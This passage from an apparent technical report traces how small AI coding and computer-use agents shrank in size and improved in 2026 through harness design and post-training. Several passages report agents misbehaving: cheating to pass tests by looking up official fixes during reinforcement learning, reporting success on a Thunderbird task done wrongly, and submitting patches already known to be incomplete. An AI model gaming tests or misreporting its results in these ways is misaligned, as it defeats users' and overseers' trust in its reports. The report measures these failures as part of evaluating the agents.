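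Two groups then passed 30% with 4-billion-parameter models, both based on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. SWE-Master-4B, built by Song and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Boss Zhipin, scored 33.4% in February 2026. SWE-TRACE-4B, built by Han, Xie and colleagues at the phone maker vivo (*SWE-TRACE*, 2026), scored 38.9%. This rose to 40.7% when a second model rated several possible actions at each step and the agent took the highest-rated one.

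Alibaba's next generation of models reached about the same level without specialist training by an outside group. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports OpenHands scores of 38.8% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B and 53.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 63.6% in the same harness, 10.5 points more than Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

A second team, at Microsoft Research in Montréal, passed 60% with a model of nearly the same size in September 2026. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 39.4% to 61.5%, averaged over three runs. The gain came from post-training, as it did for most of the small agents of 2026.

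Kim and colleagues also attributed 90.8% of the failed attempts to faulty reasoning and only 7% to stopping too early. In 69.8% of failed attempts the agent never fixed the bug, and in 24.8% it broke something else. Mistakes early in an attempt were often simple misreadings. In one case the agent took "-1 hour 30 minutes" to mean minus 60 plus 30 minutes instead of minus 90. Failures at the latest stage of an attempt were the rarest. In these, the agent found the right files and understood the task but submitted a patch that it had already acknowledged was incomplete.

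### The same model in different harnesses

Small models can be very sensitive to the harness. Kim and colleagues first ran Qwen3.5-4B in the R2E-Gym harness, which has a complicated file editor and requires a special action to finish. The model scored 8.3%, and about 96% of its attempts hit the step limit, often without submitting anything. They then wrote a simpler harness called Leaf, which has five basic tools and treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the attempt. Without further training, the model scored 37.2% in Leaf. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger open model, scored 66.5% in both harnesses.

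A low score for a small model may therefore mean only that the harness suited it badly. The early records probably understate what small models of the time could have done, as Dettmers's repairs also suggest. A high score can likewise depend on the harness. Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano in Leaf, where it passes the 60% marker, but its score fell to 56.4% when they moved it to mini-SWE-agent.

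Context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, matters about as much. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, Devstral-Small-2, the 24-billion-parameter successor to Devstral-Small, scored 50.0% with 32,000 tokens of context, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. They note that doubling the context can nearly double the memory required, so someone running an agent on a small computer may not get its published score. Summarizing earlier work can help. When Kim and colleagues had FrogNano do this each time its context filled up, it did as well with 64,000 tokens as it had with 131,000.

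The number of steps an agent is allowed to take also affects its score. Devstral-Small gained ten points when its developers raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, but gained nothing more when they raised it to 100. Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent kept improving until the limit reached about 125 steps.

### The smallest models past each marker

The table lists models that were smaller than any earlier model to reach 30% or 60%. It gives the commonly used size for each model, but Nanbeige4.2-3B has 4 billion parameters if the embedding table is included.

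| Marker | Date | Model | Parameters | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | November 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT | 72B | 30.2% | three-stage workflow | *Lingma SWE-GPT* |
| 30% | April 2025 | R2E-Gym-32B | 32B | 34.4% | R2E-Gym | Lian and colleagues |
| 30% | mid-2025 | Devstral-Small | 24B | 43.0% | OpenHands, first attempt | *Devstral* |
| 30% | January 2026 | SERA-8B | 8B | 31.7% | SWE-agent, 32,000 tokens | Shen and colleagues |
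| 30% | February 2026 | SWE-Master-4B | 4B | 33.4% | R2E-Gym | Song and colleagues |
| 30% | July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | 63.6% | OpenHands | *Nanbeige4.2-3B* |
| 60% | June 2025 | Kimi-Dev-72B | 72B | 60.4% | fixed workflow, best of 40 patches | Yang and colleagues |
| 60% | August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 60.7% | OpenAI's own harness | Song and colleagues |
| 60% | July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | 63.6% | OpenHands | *Nanbeige4.2-3B* |

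Several of these models only just passed. On a 500-task test, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the models that scored 60.4% and 60.7% might not pass on a new set of similar tasks.

The sizes also change in steps because most developers start from a model that someone else has pre-trained. Lingma SWE-GPT and Kimi-Dev both used Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while SERA-8B and SWE-Master-4B used the 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Nobody in this record tried to pass 30% with, say, 5 billion parameters in 2025. The minimum size needed may therefore have fallen earlier and more smoothly than the table suggests.

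### How fast the size has halved

If the minimum falls from S₀ to S₁ parameters over t months, it has halved log₂(S₀/S₁) times, and the average time per halving is

T = t / log₂(S₀/S₁).

Model size fell by a factor of 24, or about 4.6 halvings, in the 13 months from Kimi-Dev-72B to Nanbeige4.2-3B. That is one halving about every 2.8 months, close to the 3.3 months that *Densing Law of LLMs* estimated from general benchmarks. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because other reasonable endpoints give quite different answers.

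The comparison could instead start with an agent that chooses its own steps, since Kimi-Dev-72B needed a fixed workflow and 40 patches. In Lian and colleagues' table, the smallest open model above 60% in OpenHands in mid-2025 is GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion total parameters, which scored 64.2%. Another option is to accept gpt-oss-20b's score. The threshold could also be lower, since the 7-billion-parameter Lingma SWE-GPT and Olmedo's 1.7-billion-parameter model both scored about 18%.

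| Score | Starting model | Final model | Months | Halvings | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | GLM-4.5, 355B total, July 2025 | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 4B total, July 2026 | 12 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 60% | Kimi-Dev-72B, June 2025 | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 3B, July 2026 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 60% | Kimi-Dev-72B, June 2025 | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 4B total, July 2026 | 13 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 60% | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 4B total, July 2026 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
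| 30% | R2E-Gym-32B, April 2025 | SWE-Master-4B, February 2026 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 30% | Lingma SWE-GPT 72B, November 2024 | SWE-Master-4B, February 2026 | 15 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 30% | Lingma SWE-GPT 72B, November 2024 | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 3B, July 2026 | 20 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 18% | Lingma SWE-GPT 7B, November 2024 | mini-coder 1.7B, September 2025 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The size halved every two to five months under all of these choices. The minimum size for 60% has fallen about as fast as the minimum for 30%, and one 3-billion-parameter model now holds both records, so there is no sign in the table that small models have learned only the easier repairs.

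The range of halving times is too wide for forecasting. If the size kept halving every 2.8 months from 3 billion parameters, a model with about 160 million parameters would pass 60% in July 2027. If it halved every 4.7 months from 4 billion, the model would need about 690 million. Both figures are far below the size of the smallest model here with a useful score, Olmedo's 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the record gives little support for either projection.

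The fall in model size is smaller when measured in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Han and colleagues' larger agent, SWE-TRACE-30B, scored 63.5% and has 30.5 billion parameters, but only 3.3 billion are active. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored almost the same and needs far less memory, but it sends each token through its layers twice, so it probably does more arithmetic per token.

### The gap to large open models

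Large open models also improved over the same period. The fairest comparisons use the same harness, or at least the same context length, for the small and large models. Llama 3.1 405B is from Meta, and GLM-4.6 is the successor to GLM-4.5.

| Date | Small model | Large open model | Gap in points | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT 7B, 18.2% | Llama 3.1 405B, 24.6% | 6.4 | three-stage workflow |
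| mid-2025 | Devstral-Small 24B, 43.0% | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 69.6% | 26.6 | OpenHands |
| January 2026 | SERA-8B, 31.7% | GLM-4.6 357B, 60.8% | 29.1 | 32,000 tokens |
| September 2026 | FrogNano 4B, 61.5% | MiniMax-M2.5, 66.5% | 5.0 | Leaf |

The gap between small and large models was narrow in 2024 because the large model was weak, with no special training for software repair. The 72-billion-parameter version of Lingma SWE-GPT beat that large model by more than five points. By mid-2025 developers were building large open models to work as agents, and the gap widened considerably. The small models of 2026 then closed most of it.

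The last row probably understates the gap. MiniMax-M2.5 was several months old by September 2026, and large models score higher in other harnesses. Song and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.1, the predecessor of M2.5, at 74.0% in its developer's harness, with GLM-4.7 at 73.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 73.1%. FrogNano is about 12 points below those scores.

The time small models take to catch up with large ones is easier to measure. In July 2025, GLM-4.5, with 355 billion total parameters, scored 64.2% in the OpenHands harness. A year later, Nanbeige4.2-3B came within a point of that score in the same harness with about one-ninetieth as many parameters.

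## How small computer-use agents have become

Computer-use agents have shrunk too, though not as far as coding agents. In early 2024, no model that worked from screenshots alone scored above 6% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks. In November 2026, NorthCUA-Nano, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, scored 78.9% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives test results after each stage of the model's training, which makes NorthCUA-Nano a good example of how a small model learns to use a screen.

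### What a screen demands

A coding agent can name the file or function it wants. A computer-use agent has to turn an intention such as "choose the zoom tool" into a point on an image, a skill that researchers call grounding. The model receives a screenshot and a description, and returns the coordinates of the matching control. Screens vary in size, so Zhang and colleagues rescale a pixel at (x, y), on a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high, to

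(1000x/W, 1000y/H).

On a 1920 × 1080 screen, a button at pixel (960, 270) becomes (500, 250) in the model's coordinates. If the model's first number is off by 10, the click lands about 19 pixels to one side, enough to miss many toolbar icons.

Small controls are especially hard for small models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test that uses screenshots of professional software, NorthCUA-Nano found 78.3% of the targets that were at least 32 pixels wide and tall, but only 53.4% of those less than 16 pixels wide or tall. NorthCUA-Pro, a 397-billion-parameter model from the same developers, found 95.9% of the larger targets and 92.1% of the smaller ones.

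Besides its trouble with precision, Nano often seems unable to interpret symbols. Among targets of 16 to 32 pixels, it found 84.6% of the text labels but only 53.1% of the icons. NorthCUA-Mini, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, found 89.0% of the same icons. This is consistent with Bojie Li's finding that factual knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

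Some actions need more than one accurate click. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *OSExpert* that agents struggle to select an exact stretch of text, drag something to an exact pixel or trace an object's outline in a picture. The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of training data for such movements.

The agent also has to keep track of what has happened. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, so the NorthCUA harness keeps only the recent ones and can replace older history with a summary. A figure the agent saw early in a task may survive only in that summary. Even the latest screenshot can be out of date. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster link between agent and machine. With that link, one screenshot taken after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window didn't show the window. It appeared in the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds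 later, although the agent had done nothing in between.

Recovering from a mistake is harder in computer use than in coding, because a wrong click often produces no error message. Small agents can get stuck, but they can also make errors they don't detect. Wei and colleagues describe how an agent may change the wrong setting and then continue with otherwise sensible steps.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 9-billion-parameter model in training that was asked to hide the "Get Messages" button in the email program Thunderbird. In one attempt, the model hid the whole header containing the button, while in another it opened the header's menu and unticked only that button. Both times it then closed the program and reported success, but only the second attempt did what the user asked.

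### Grounding came first

Small models became good at finding on-screen controls before they became good at finishing tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model available by May 2026, scored 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding controls. That was 5.8 points below OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests finishing tasks, it scored 52.3%, 30.9 points below Sol.

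An even smaller model did nearly as well at grounding. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent-4B scored 67.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while Moonshot's Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 67.7%. A few billion parameters can therefore be enough to match some very large models at grounding. The comparison doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because the Alibaba model is a specialist and Kimi-K3 is a general-purpose model.

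Grounding is easier to teach than whole tasks because its training examples take less work to make. Each one needs only a screenshot, a description and the right location, while a recorded session of a whole task also needs a working machine, suitable files and some way to check the result.

Programs can produce many of the grounding examples automatically. For *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group used a program to place targets in realistic web pages and apps. Because the program sets each target's position, it can mark the model's answers without human help. It can also make the examples harder or easier.

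Zhang and colleagues used software manuals to teach models what unfamiliar icons do. Ample Bass P, a program that imitates a bass guitar, has a row of buttons with small symbols for different playing techniques. The manual identified one as "Legato Slide", so the team could pair the button's location with an instruction to activate that technique. In a later test, a NorthCUA model found the button in a different screenshot without seeing the manual.

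Research followed roughly the same order. In 2024, SeeClick studied grounding as a separate stage of training. In 2025, UI-TARS and OpenCUA also trained models to reason and carry out sequences of actions. Fara-7B, from the same year, was an early attempt to do this with only 7 billion parameters, using automatically generated data.

### The record on OSWorld

CogAgent, an open 18-billion-parameter model built for reading screens, was among the models that scored below 6% in 2024. These models had 15 steps per task on the original OSWorld. The later scores below are all on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, so some of the improvement since 2024 comes from the corrections. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 steps per task and left out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, leaving 361.

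Most of the other scores come from developers who chose their own test conditions. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for several small models without giving step limits. Some developers also give credit for partly finished tasks, which raises the score.

The agents don't all use the same tools. NorthCUA-Nano works through mouse and keyboard actions. The agent in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can also send commands directly to the operating system, and these made up 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes another agent with a command line. The harness in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) also adds a text-editing tool, so the model can change a data file without opening a spreadsheet program. A high score for an agent with these extra tools partly reflects skill at coding.

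The table lists the main results for open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, and one larger model from 2025 for comparison. It includes a 27-billion-parameter agent from Tencent, described in *UI-Mate* (2026). "By" means the model's score had appeared by that date.

| Date | Model | Parameters | OSWorld-Verified | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 72B | 45.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
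| by May 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, before specialist training | 9B | 41.8% | *OpenComputer* |
| by May 2026 | EvoCUA-8B | 8B | 46.1% | *OpenComputer* |
| by May 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 8B | 52.3% | *OpenComputer* |
| July 2026 | ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 68.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 27B | 79.5%, with partial credit | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| August 2026 | UI-Mate-27B | 27B | 77.0% | *UI-Mate* |
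| September 2026 | UI-Venus-2-9B | 9B | 70.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2026 | UI-Venus-2-27B | 27B | 80.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| by November 2026 | MAI-Gym-9B | 9B | 76.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| November 2026 | NorthCUA-Nano | 9B | 78.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

The model size needed to score about 45% fell ninefold, or about 3.2 halvings, from OpenCUA-72B to EvoCUA-8B. This took at most 17 months, since OpenCUA-72B dates from 2025 and EvoCUA-8B had appeared by May 2026. The size therefore halved every five and a half months or less on average, which is similar to the slower estimates for coding.

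After that, the smallest models in the table stayed at 8 or 9 billion parameters while their scores rose by more than 30 points. But the minimum size needed for higher scores kept falling. UI-Mate-27B scored 77.0% in August, and three months later NorthCUA-Nano beat that score with a third of the parameters.

The harness can change a small model's score by almost as much as several months of progress. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 27.0% on OSWorld-Verified alone and 46.9% in the StructAgent harness. With three other harnesses, it scored between 40.2% and 43.3%. On tasks in the Calc spreadsheet program, StructAgent raised the model's score from 8.5% to 59.6%.

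A more elaborate harness can lower an agent's score. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of personal computer tasks, giving Qwen3.5-9B a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard cut its average score for partial progress from 20.2% to 7.0%. The differences of a few points between the 9-billion-parameter agents in the table may therefore be weak evidence of which model is better.

### How NorthCUA-Nano learned

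Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, Alibaba's general-purpose model, and trained it in three stages. The first combined grounding with recorded sessions, the second used a few long, carefully checked sessions, and the third was reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Training material | Score afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as released | none from NorthCUA | 41.8% | |
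| Broad training | over 100,000 sessions and about 40,000 grounding examples | 68.7% | 26.9 |
| Imitation of long sessions | about 3,000 checked sessions | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks | 78.9% | 2.9 |

(The last gain is 2.9 points before rounding.)

The first stage, broad training, needed a huge supply of tasks that an agent could attempt. Zhang and colleagues collected tens of thousands of requests and task ideas from forums, wikiHow and help pages, but many required files that the developers didn't have. An AI agent found or created the missing files. For a request to compare orders with shipments, it might find a table of orders and create a shipment table with matching order numbers.

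Agents then attempted the tasks on virtual machines. An AI evaluator inspected each attempt and the final state of the machine, and selected attempts that had completed the task. The selected attempts contained more than 4 million steps in dozens of programs. For each step, the model learned to predict the recorded response from the request, the recent screenshots and the history up to that point.

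The same mixture included the grounding examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the 26.9-point gain came from learning to find controls and how much came from learning to finish tasks. Some of the gain may also come from NorthCUA's harness, because the starting score is Alibaba's published figure.

Qwen3.5-9B was already a strong starting point, scoring only 3.2 points below OpenCUA-72B. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) notes that the ScaleCUA and ProCUA projects also began with models that were already good at grounding, coding and acting as agents. Progress in general-purpose models therefore accounts for a substantial part of the fall in size.

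The second stage trained the model to imitate far fewer but longer sessions, which averaged about 100 steps, compared with about 40 in the first stage. Zhang and colleagues used only sessions that a program confirmed had reached the right result. Ordinary attempts at some of these tasks kept failing, so the researchers divided the work into milestones and saved the machine's state after each one.

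In one example, the agent has to update a business record, prepare a report and export it as a searchable PDF. If the PDF's text is only an image, the next attempt can restart from the finished report instead of from the beginning. The completed session still has to pass the checks for the whole task before the model learns from it.

This stage helped the larger NorthCUA-Mini more than Nano. The two had scored almost the same after broad training, at 68.3% and 68.7%, but Mini then gained 15.0 points from the long sessions, twice as many as Nano.

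In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own attempts at tasks on virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues first had it try each candidate task at least five times and kept those with both successes and failures, because the model learns nothing from comparing attempts that all succeed or all fail.

Each new attempt started on a separate machine with the same files, and a program awarded 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the Thunderbird example, five of eight attempts succeeded, for an average reward of 0.625. Training made the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The attempt that hid the whole header received a 0, even though its first five actions matched those of a successful attempt.

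The 2.9-point gain is small for a 361-task test, where a score near 79% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. But all three NorthCUA models improved at this stage on both desktop and web tasks, so the gain is probably real.

### Comparison with coding

In this record, model sizes started falling somewhat later for computer use than for coding. The first open-weight model to reach 30% on SWE-bench Verified did so in November 2024, with 72 billion parameters. OpenCUA-72B was the first in this record to pass 30% on OSWorld-Verified, in 2025. The two percentages measure different things, so they show when models became useful on each test but can't be used to compare the tests' difficulty.

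Computer-use agents have also not become as small as coding agents. Coding agents with 3 or 4 billion parameters score above 60% on their test, while the smallest computer-use agents here that do so have 9 billion. Smaller computer-use agents may be able to reach that score too, but results for them are not always published. For example, Alibaba trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent but reported an OSWorld-Verified result only for the 27-billion-parameter version. As in coding, the sizes depend partly on which pre-trained models are available, and many developers start from Qwen3.5-9B.

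Counting only active parameters removes most of the difference. NorthCUA-Mini uses 3 billion parameters per token and scored 85.3%, but it still needs far more memory than a 3-billion-parameter coding agent.

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, NorthCUA-Nano scored 78.9%, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 (78.7%). It was 7.1 points behind Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) and 9.7 points behind NorthCUA-Pro, which had the highest score (88.6%). The gap to the newest closed models is probably wider. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 91.6% for GPT-6 Astra, although they used 50 selected tasks and gave partial credit. FrogNano's gap to large open models in coding was similar.

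Nano also scores above the 72.4% that students achieved on the original OSWorld. But OSWorld runs on Linux, where agents do unusually well. *OS-Omni* (2026) tests agents on several operating systems. All three leading models beat people on Linux, but on macOS the best model was 25.6 points behind people. Small agents also score much lower on newer desktop tests, including *OpenComputer*, *MyPCBench* and OSWorld 2.0. The best open-weight model in *OSWorld-Pro* reaches only 55.1%.

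## How post-training turns a small model into an agent

Most of the small agents in the record began as general-purpose models that another company had trained. Developers turned them into agents through post-training, usually by training them to imitate successful attempts and then using reinforcement learning, as with NorthCUA-Nano. Microsoft used reinforcement learning alone for FrogNano, its 4-billion-parameter coding agent, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 22 points. But a small agent's score also depends on its harness and starting model, so a high score doesn't show how much post-training contributed.

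### Tasks that a program can check

Both methods need a large supply of tasks and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Software suits them well because most projects come with tests. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* describes how its developers turned old changes to GitHub projects into practice tasks:

1. They chose a past change to a project's code.
2. They rebuilt the project as it stood just before the change, in a container (an isolated environment with all the software the project needs).
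3. They wrote a description of the task, and hid the original fix and the grading tests from the agent.
4. They ran the tests with and without the original fix, as the makers of SWE-bench had done.
5. They compared the description, the tests and the fix, and repaired or discarded any task in which these disagreed.

The developers also ran their model on a few starter tasks, sorted its failures by type, and looked for projects that would exercise those weaknesses.

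Another way to create tasks is to break working code, but the resulting tasks are often useless because no test covers the broken part. Han and colleagues therefore ran each project's tests to see which functions they relied on, then had a language model break only those functions. The share of usable bugs rose from 35.0% to 50.7%. They made about 140,000 bugs in 77 projects and kept 60,000.

### Imitating successful attempts

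The examples for imitation usually come from larger models. Song and colleagues had two of them, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, attempt each task 3 to 12 times. In one collection of 6,542 real tasks, the two models solved 4,268 at least once and produced 10,861 successful trajectories. Song and colleagues dropped the trajectories that were very long or contained malformed commands, along with every task that the two models had always solved, which left 7,157 trajectories. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% after training on data filtered for difficulty in this way, compared with 54.2% after training on a random selection of successful trajectories.

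The small model learns to reproduce the teacher's actions one at a time. Even a successful trajectory can contain mistakes, so Nanbeige's developers marked each turn as good or bad. They based this on what happened when the commands ran and on a set of written criteria. Training then reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ).

Here aₜ is the teacher's action at turn t, hₜ is everything before it, and p is the probability the small model assigns to that action. The mask mₜ is 1 for a good turn and 0 for a bad one.

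Suppose the teacher searches the SymPy project for "kernSS", finds nothing and then searches for "kernS". The mask removes the misspelled search from the loss, but the search and its empty result stay in the history for the next turn. The model therefore learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. Developers usually also mask the tools' outputs, because the agent never has to write them.

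Nanbeige's developers collected attempts in several harnesses, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code, each with its own commands and way of editing files. A model trained on the same kind of repair in all of them is less likely to depend on the conventions of any one harness.

They also changed the mixture of training data over time. The table shows each data type's share of the tokens the model learned to predict.

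| Stage | Longest input, in tokens | Science and math reasoning | General instructions | Agent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64,000 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Second | 128,000 | 47.8% | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Third | 256,000 | 22.4% | 8.7% | 68.9% |

The developers taught reasoning first to give the model something to build on when it moved to long tasks. The longest trajectories also fit only in the later stages. The developers don't compare this schedule with a fixed mixture, so it is unclear how much the order helped.

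More training examples help, up to a point. When Song and colleagues increased the training set from zero to about 60,000 samples, their 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, but the score had nearly leveled off by 48,000. The model also needed fewer turns per task, about 94 instead of 115.

### Reinforcement learning on test results

In reinforcement learning for coding, the hidden tests decide whether each of the model's own attempts earns a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the developers discussed here compare several attempts at the same task. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

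Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose three of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29, and each failing attempt gets about −0.77. Other results give different values:

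| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

This is a particular problem for small models, which almost never solve many ordinary tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

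1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

That is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 1%. Most of the computation spent on very hard tasks is therefore wasted. Nanbeige's developers limited this stage to fairly easy tasks with short trajectories, which they found produced larger gains and steadier training than harder ones.

The advantage also applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless search in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Useful actions tend to stand out only over many attempts. Nanbeige's developers made the feedback more precise by adding separate rewards for individual turns, based on whether the tool call was correct and how much useful information it produced. On their own validation tasks, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20% and the overall score rose from 66 to a peak of 71.

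Attempts that run out of time or steps can also disrupt training. Early in Song and colleagues' training, about 20% of attempts ended this way, often because the model kept writing and rerunning its own tests instead of submitting. These attempts received no reward, even though about a quarter of them had already fixed the bug. Training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by submitting whatever patch existed when the attempt ended and giving it half the usual reward if it passed.

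### How Microsoft trained FrogNano

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in five rounds, each with about 300 new synthetic tasks. They kept the tasks near the limit of what the model could do by rewriting them as it improved. A separate, stronger model took a real project and wrote a new problem, a fix and hidden tests. After a program confirmed that the tests worked, the current version of the small model attempted the task several times. If it always failed or always succeeded, the stronger model could revise the task and the small model would try again.

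One task concerned a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. Kim and colleagues show three versions with the same code, fix and tests but different descriptions:

- The first didn't say whether points on the edge of the interval counted, and the model never solved it.
- The second explained how to treat the edges and measure the width, and the model solved it half the time.
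- The third named the faulty method, the input that broke it and the resulting error, and the model always solved it.

The second version went into training. It was also the longest, so a longer description did not make the task harder.

In the first four rounds, Kim and colleagues aimed for tasks that the model solved about half the time. Each round had 200 updates to the model, and each update used eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, for a total of about 256,000 attempts over five rounds. The table gives the SWE-bench Verified scores from the main experiment, followed by those from a later evaluation of the same versions of the model.

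| Version | Main score | Gain in points | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | | 39.4% |
| Round 1 | 49.1% | 9.7 | 48.2% |
| Round 2 | 53.1% | 4.0 | 53.4% |
| Round 3 | 56.7% | 3.6 | 58.3% |
| Round 4 | 59.1% | 2.4 | 58.6% |
| Round 5 | 61.5% | 2.4 | 61.6% |

The first round produced 44% of the total gain. The later gains are small enough that chance affects them noticeably. For example, round 4 added 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.3 in the other. The total gain of about 22 points is much larger than this variation, and the score had not clearly leveled off when training stopped.

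The first attempt at round 5 produced less improvement than earlier rounds. Kim and colleagues switched to a better task-writing model and to harder tasks, which the small model solved at most half the time. They also made the tasks more varied. Bug fixes fell from 85.2% of the tasks in round 1 to 40.7% in the new round 5, which had more requests to add features, reorganize code or make it faster.

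The model also checked its work more often, running some kind of check in 94.3% of its SWE-bench Verified attempts by the end of training, up from 53.4% before. Among attempts at the same training task, successful ones were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed ones to include a test after the final edit. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with what a reward for passing tests should encourage.

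Synthetic tasks worked about as well as real ones. Kim and colleagues separately trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 300 real tasks, chosen because the model solved them sometimes but not always, and it reached 48.0%. It had reached 49.1% after the first synthetic round, but the difference could easily be chance. The main advantage of synthetic tasks is that a developer can produce new ones at the right difficulty after every round, while finding suitable real tasks requires having the model attempt a very large number of them first.

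The 61.5% may be slightly high for two reasons. Kim and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to carry into the next round, which favors versions that happened to do well on it. Rewarding a model for passing tests can also encourage cheating, such as looking up the official fix. They confirmed cheating in about 3% of the final model's attempts and report that the harness blocked all of it, but their appendix labels one attempt at a Django task an effective hack, and its patch was nearly identical to the official fix. Even if every confirmed cheating attempt had succeeded, cheating would account for only about three points.

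### New ability or better reliability

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score without teaching it to solve anything new. If a model already fixes a bug in one attempt out of five, training may only make it succeed more often. Researchers check for this by measuring pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A model that solves a task with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of at least one success in k attempts. Suppose training raises p from 20% to 60%. The trained model leads by 40 points on one attempt. With eight attempts, the chances rise to 83% and almost 100%, so the lead shrinks to 17 points. So if training had only made occasional successes more frequent, FrogNano's lead over the untrained model should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

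Kim and colleagues found that FrogNano's lead over the untrained model stayed about the same up to eight attempts. This is fairly good evidence that FrogNano can solve some tasks that the untrained model couldn't solve in practice. The untrained model might still solve them on rare occasions, since a model that solves a task 1% of the time will usually fail eight times in a row. Olmedo's 4-billion-parameter model of 2025 fixed more than twice as many bugs in 100 attempts as in one, so a comparison with hundreds of attempts might give a different answer.

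Nanbeige4.2-3B is a clearer example of improved reliability. After imitation training, it still repeated itself, failed to stop or produced badly formatted answers. Its developers then used reinforcement learning, mostly on general questions rather than agent tasks, to reward answers that were correct, well formatted and complete. Its score on PinchBench-V2, a test of everyday assistant tasks, rose from 55.9% to 71.1% after the first phase of this training and to 75.5% after the second. The developers conclude that many of its failures as an agent had come from these faults, not from poor reasoning.

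### How much comes from the harness

The harness can matter more than the training. Switching the harness from R2E-Gym to Leaf raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 8.3% to 37.2% before any further training, while the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 stayed at 66.5%. Leaf's tools resemble those in Anthropic's Claude Code. Kim and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5-4B with similar tools, although the model's public documentation doesn't confirm this.

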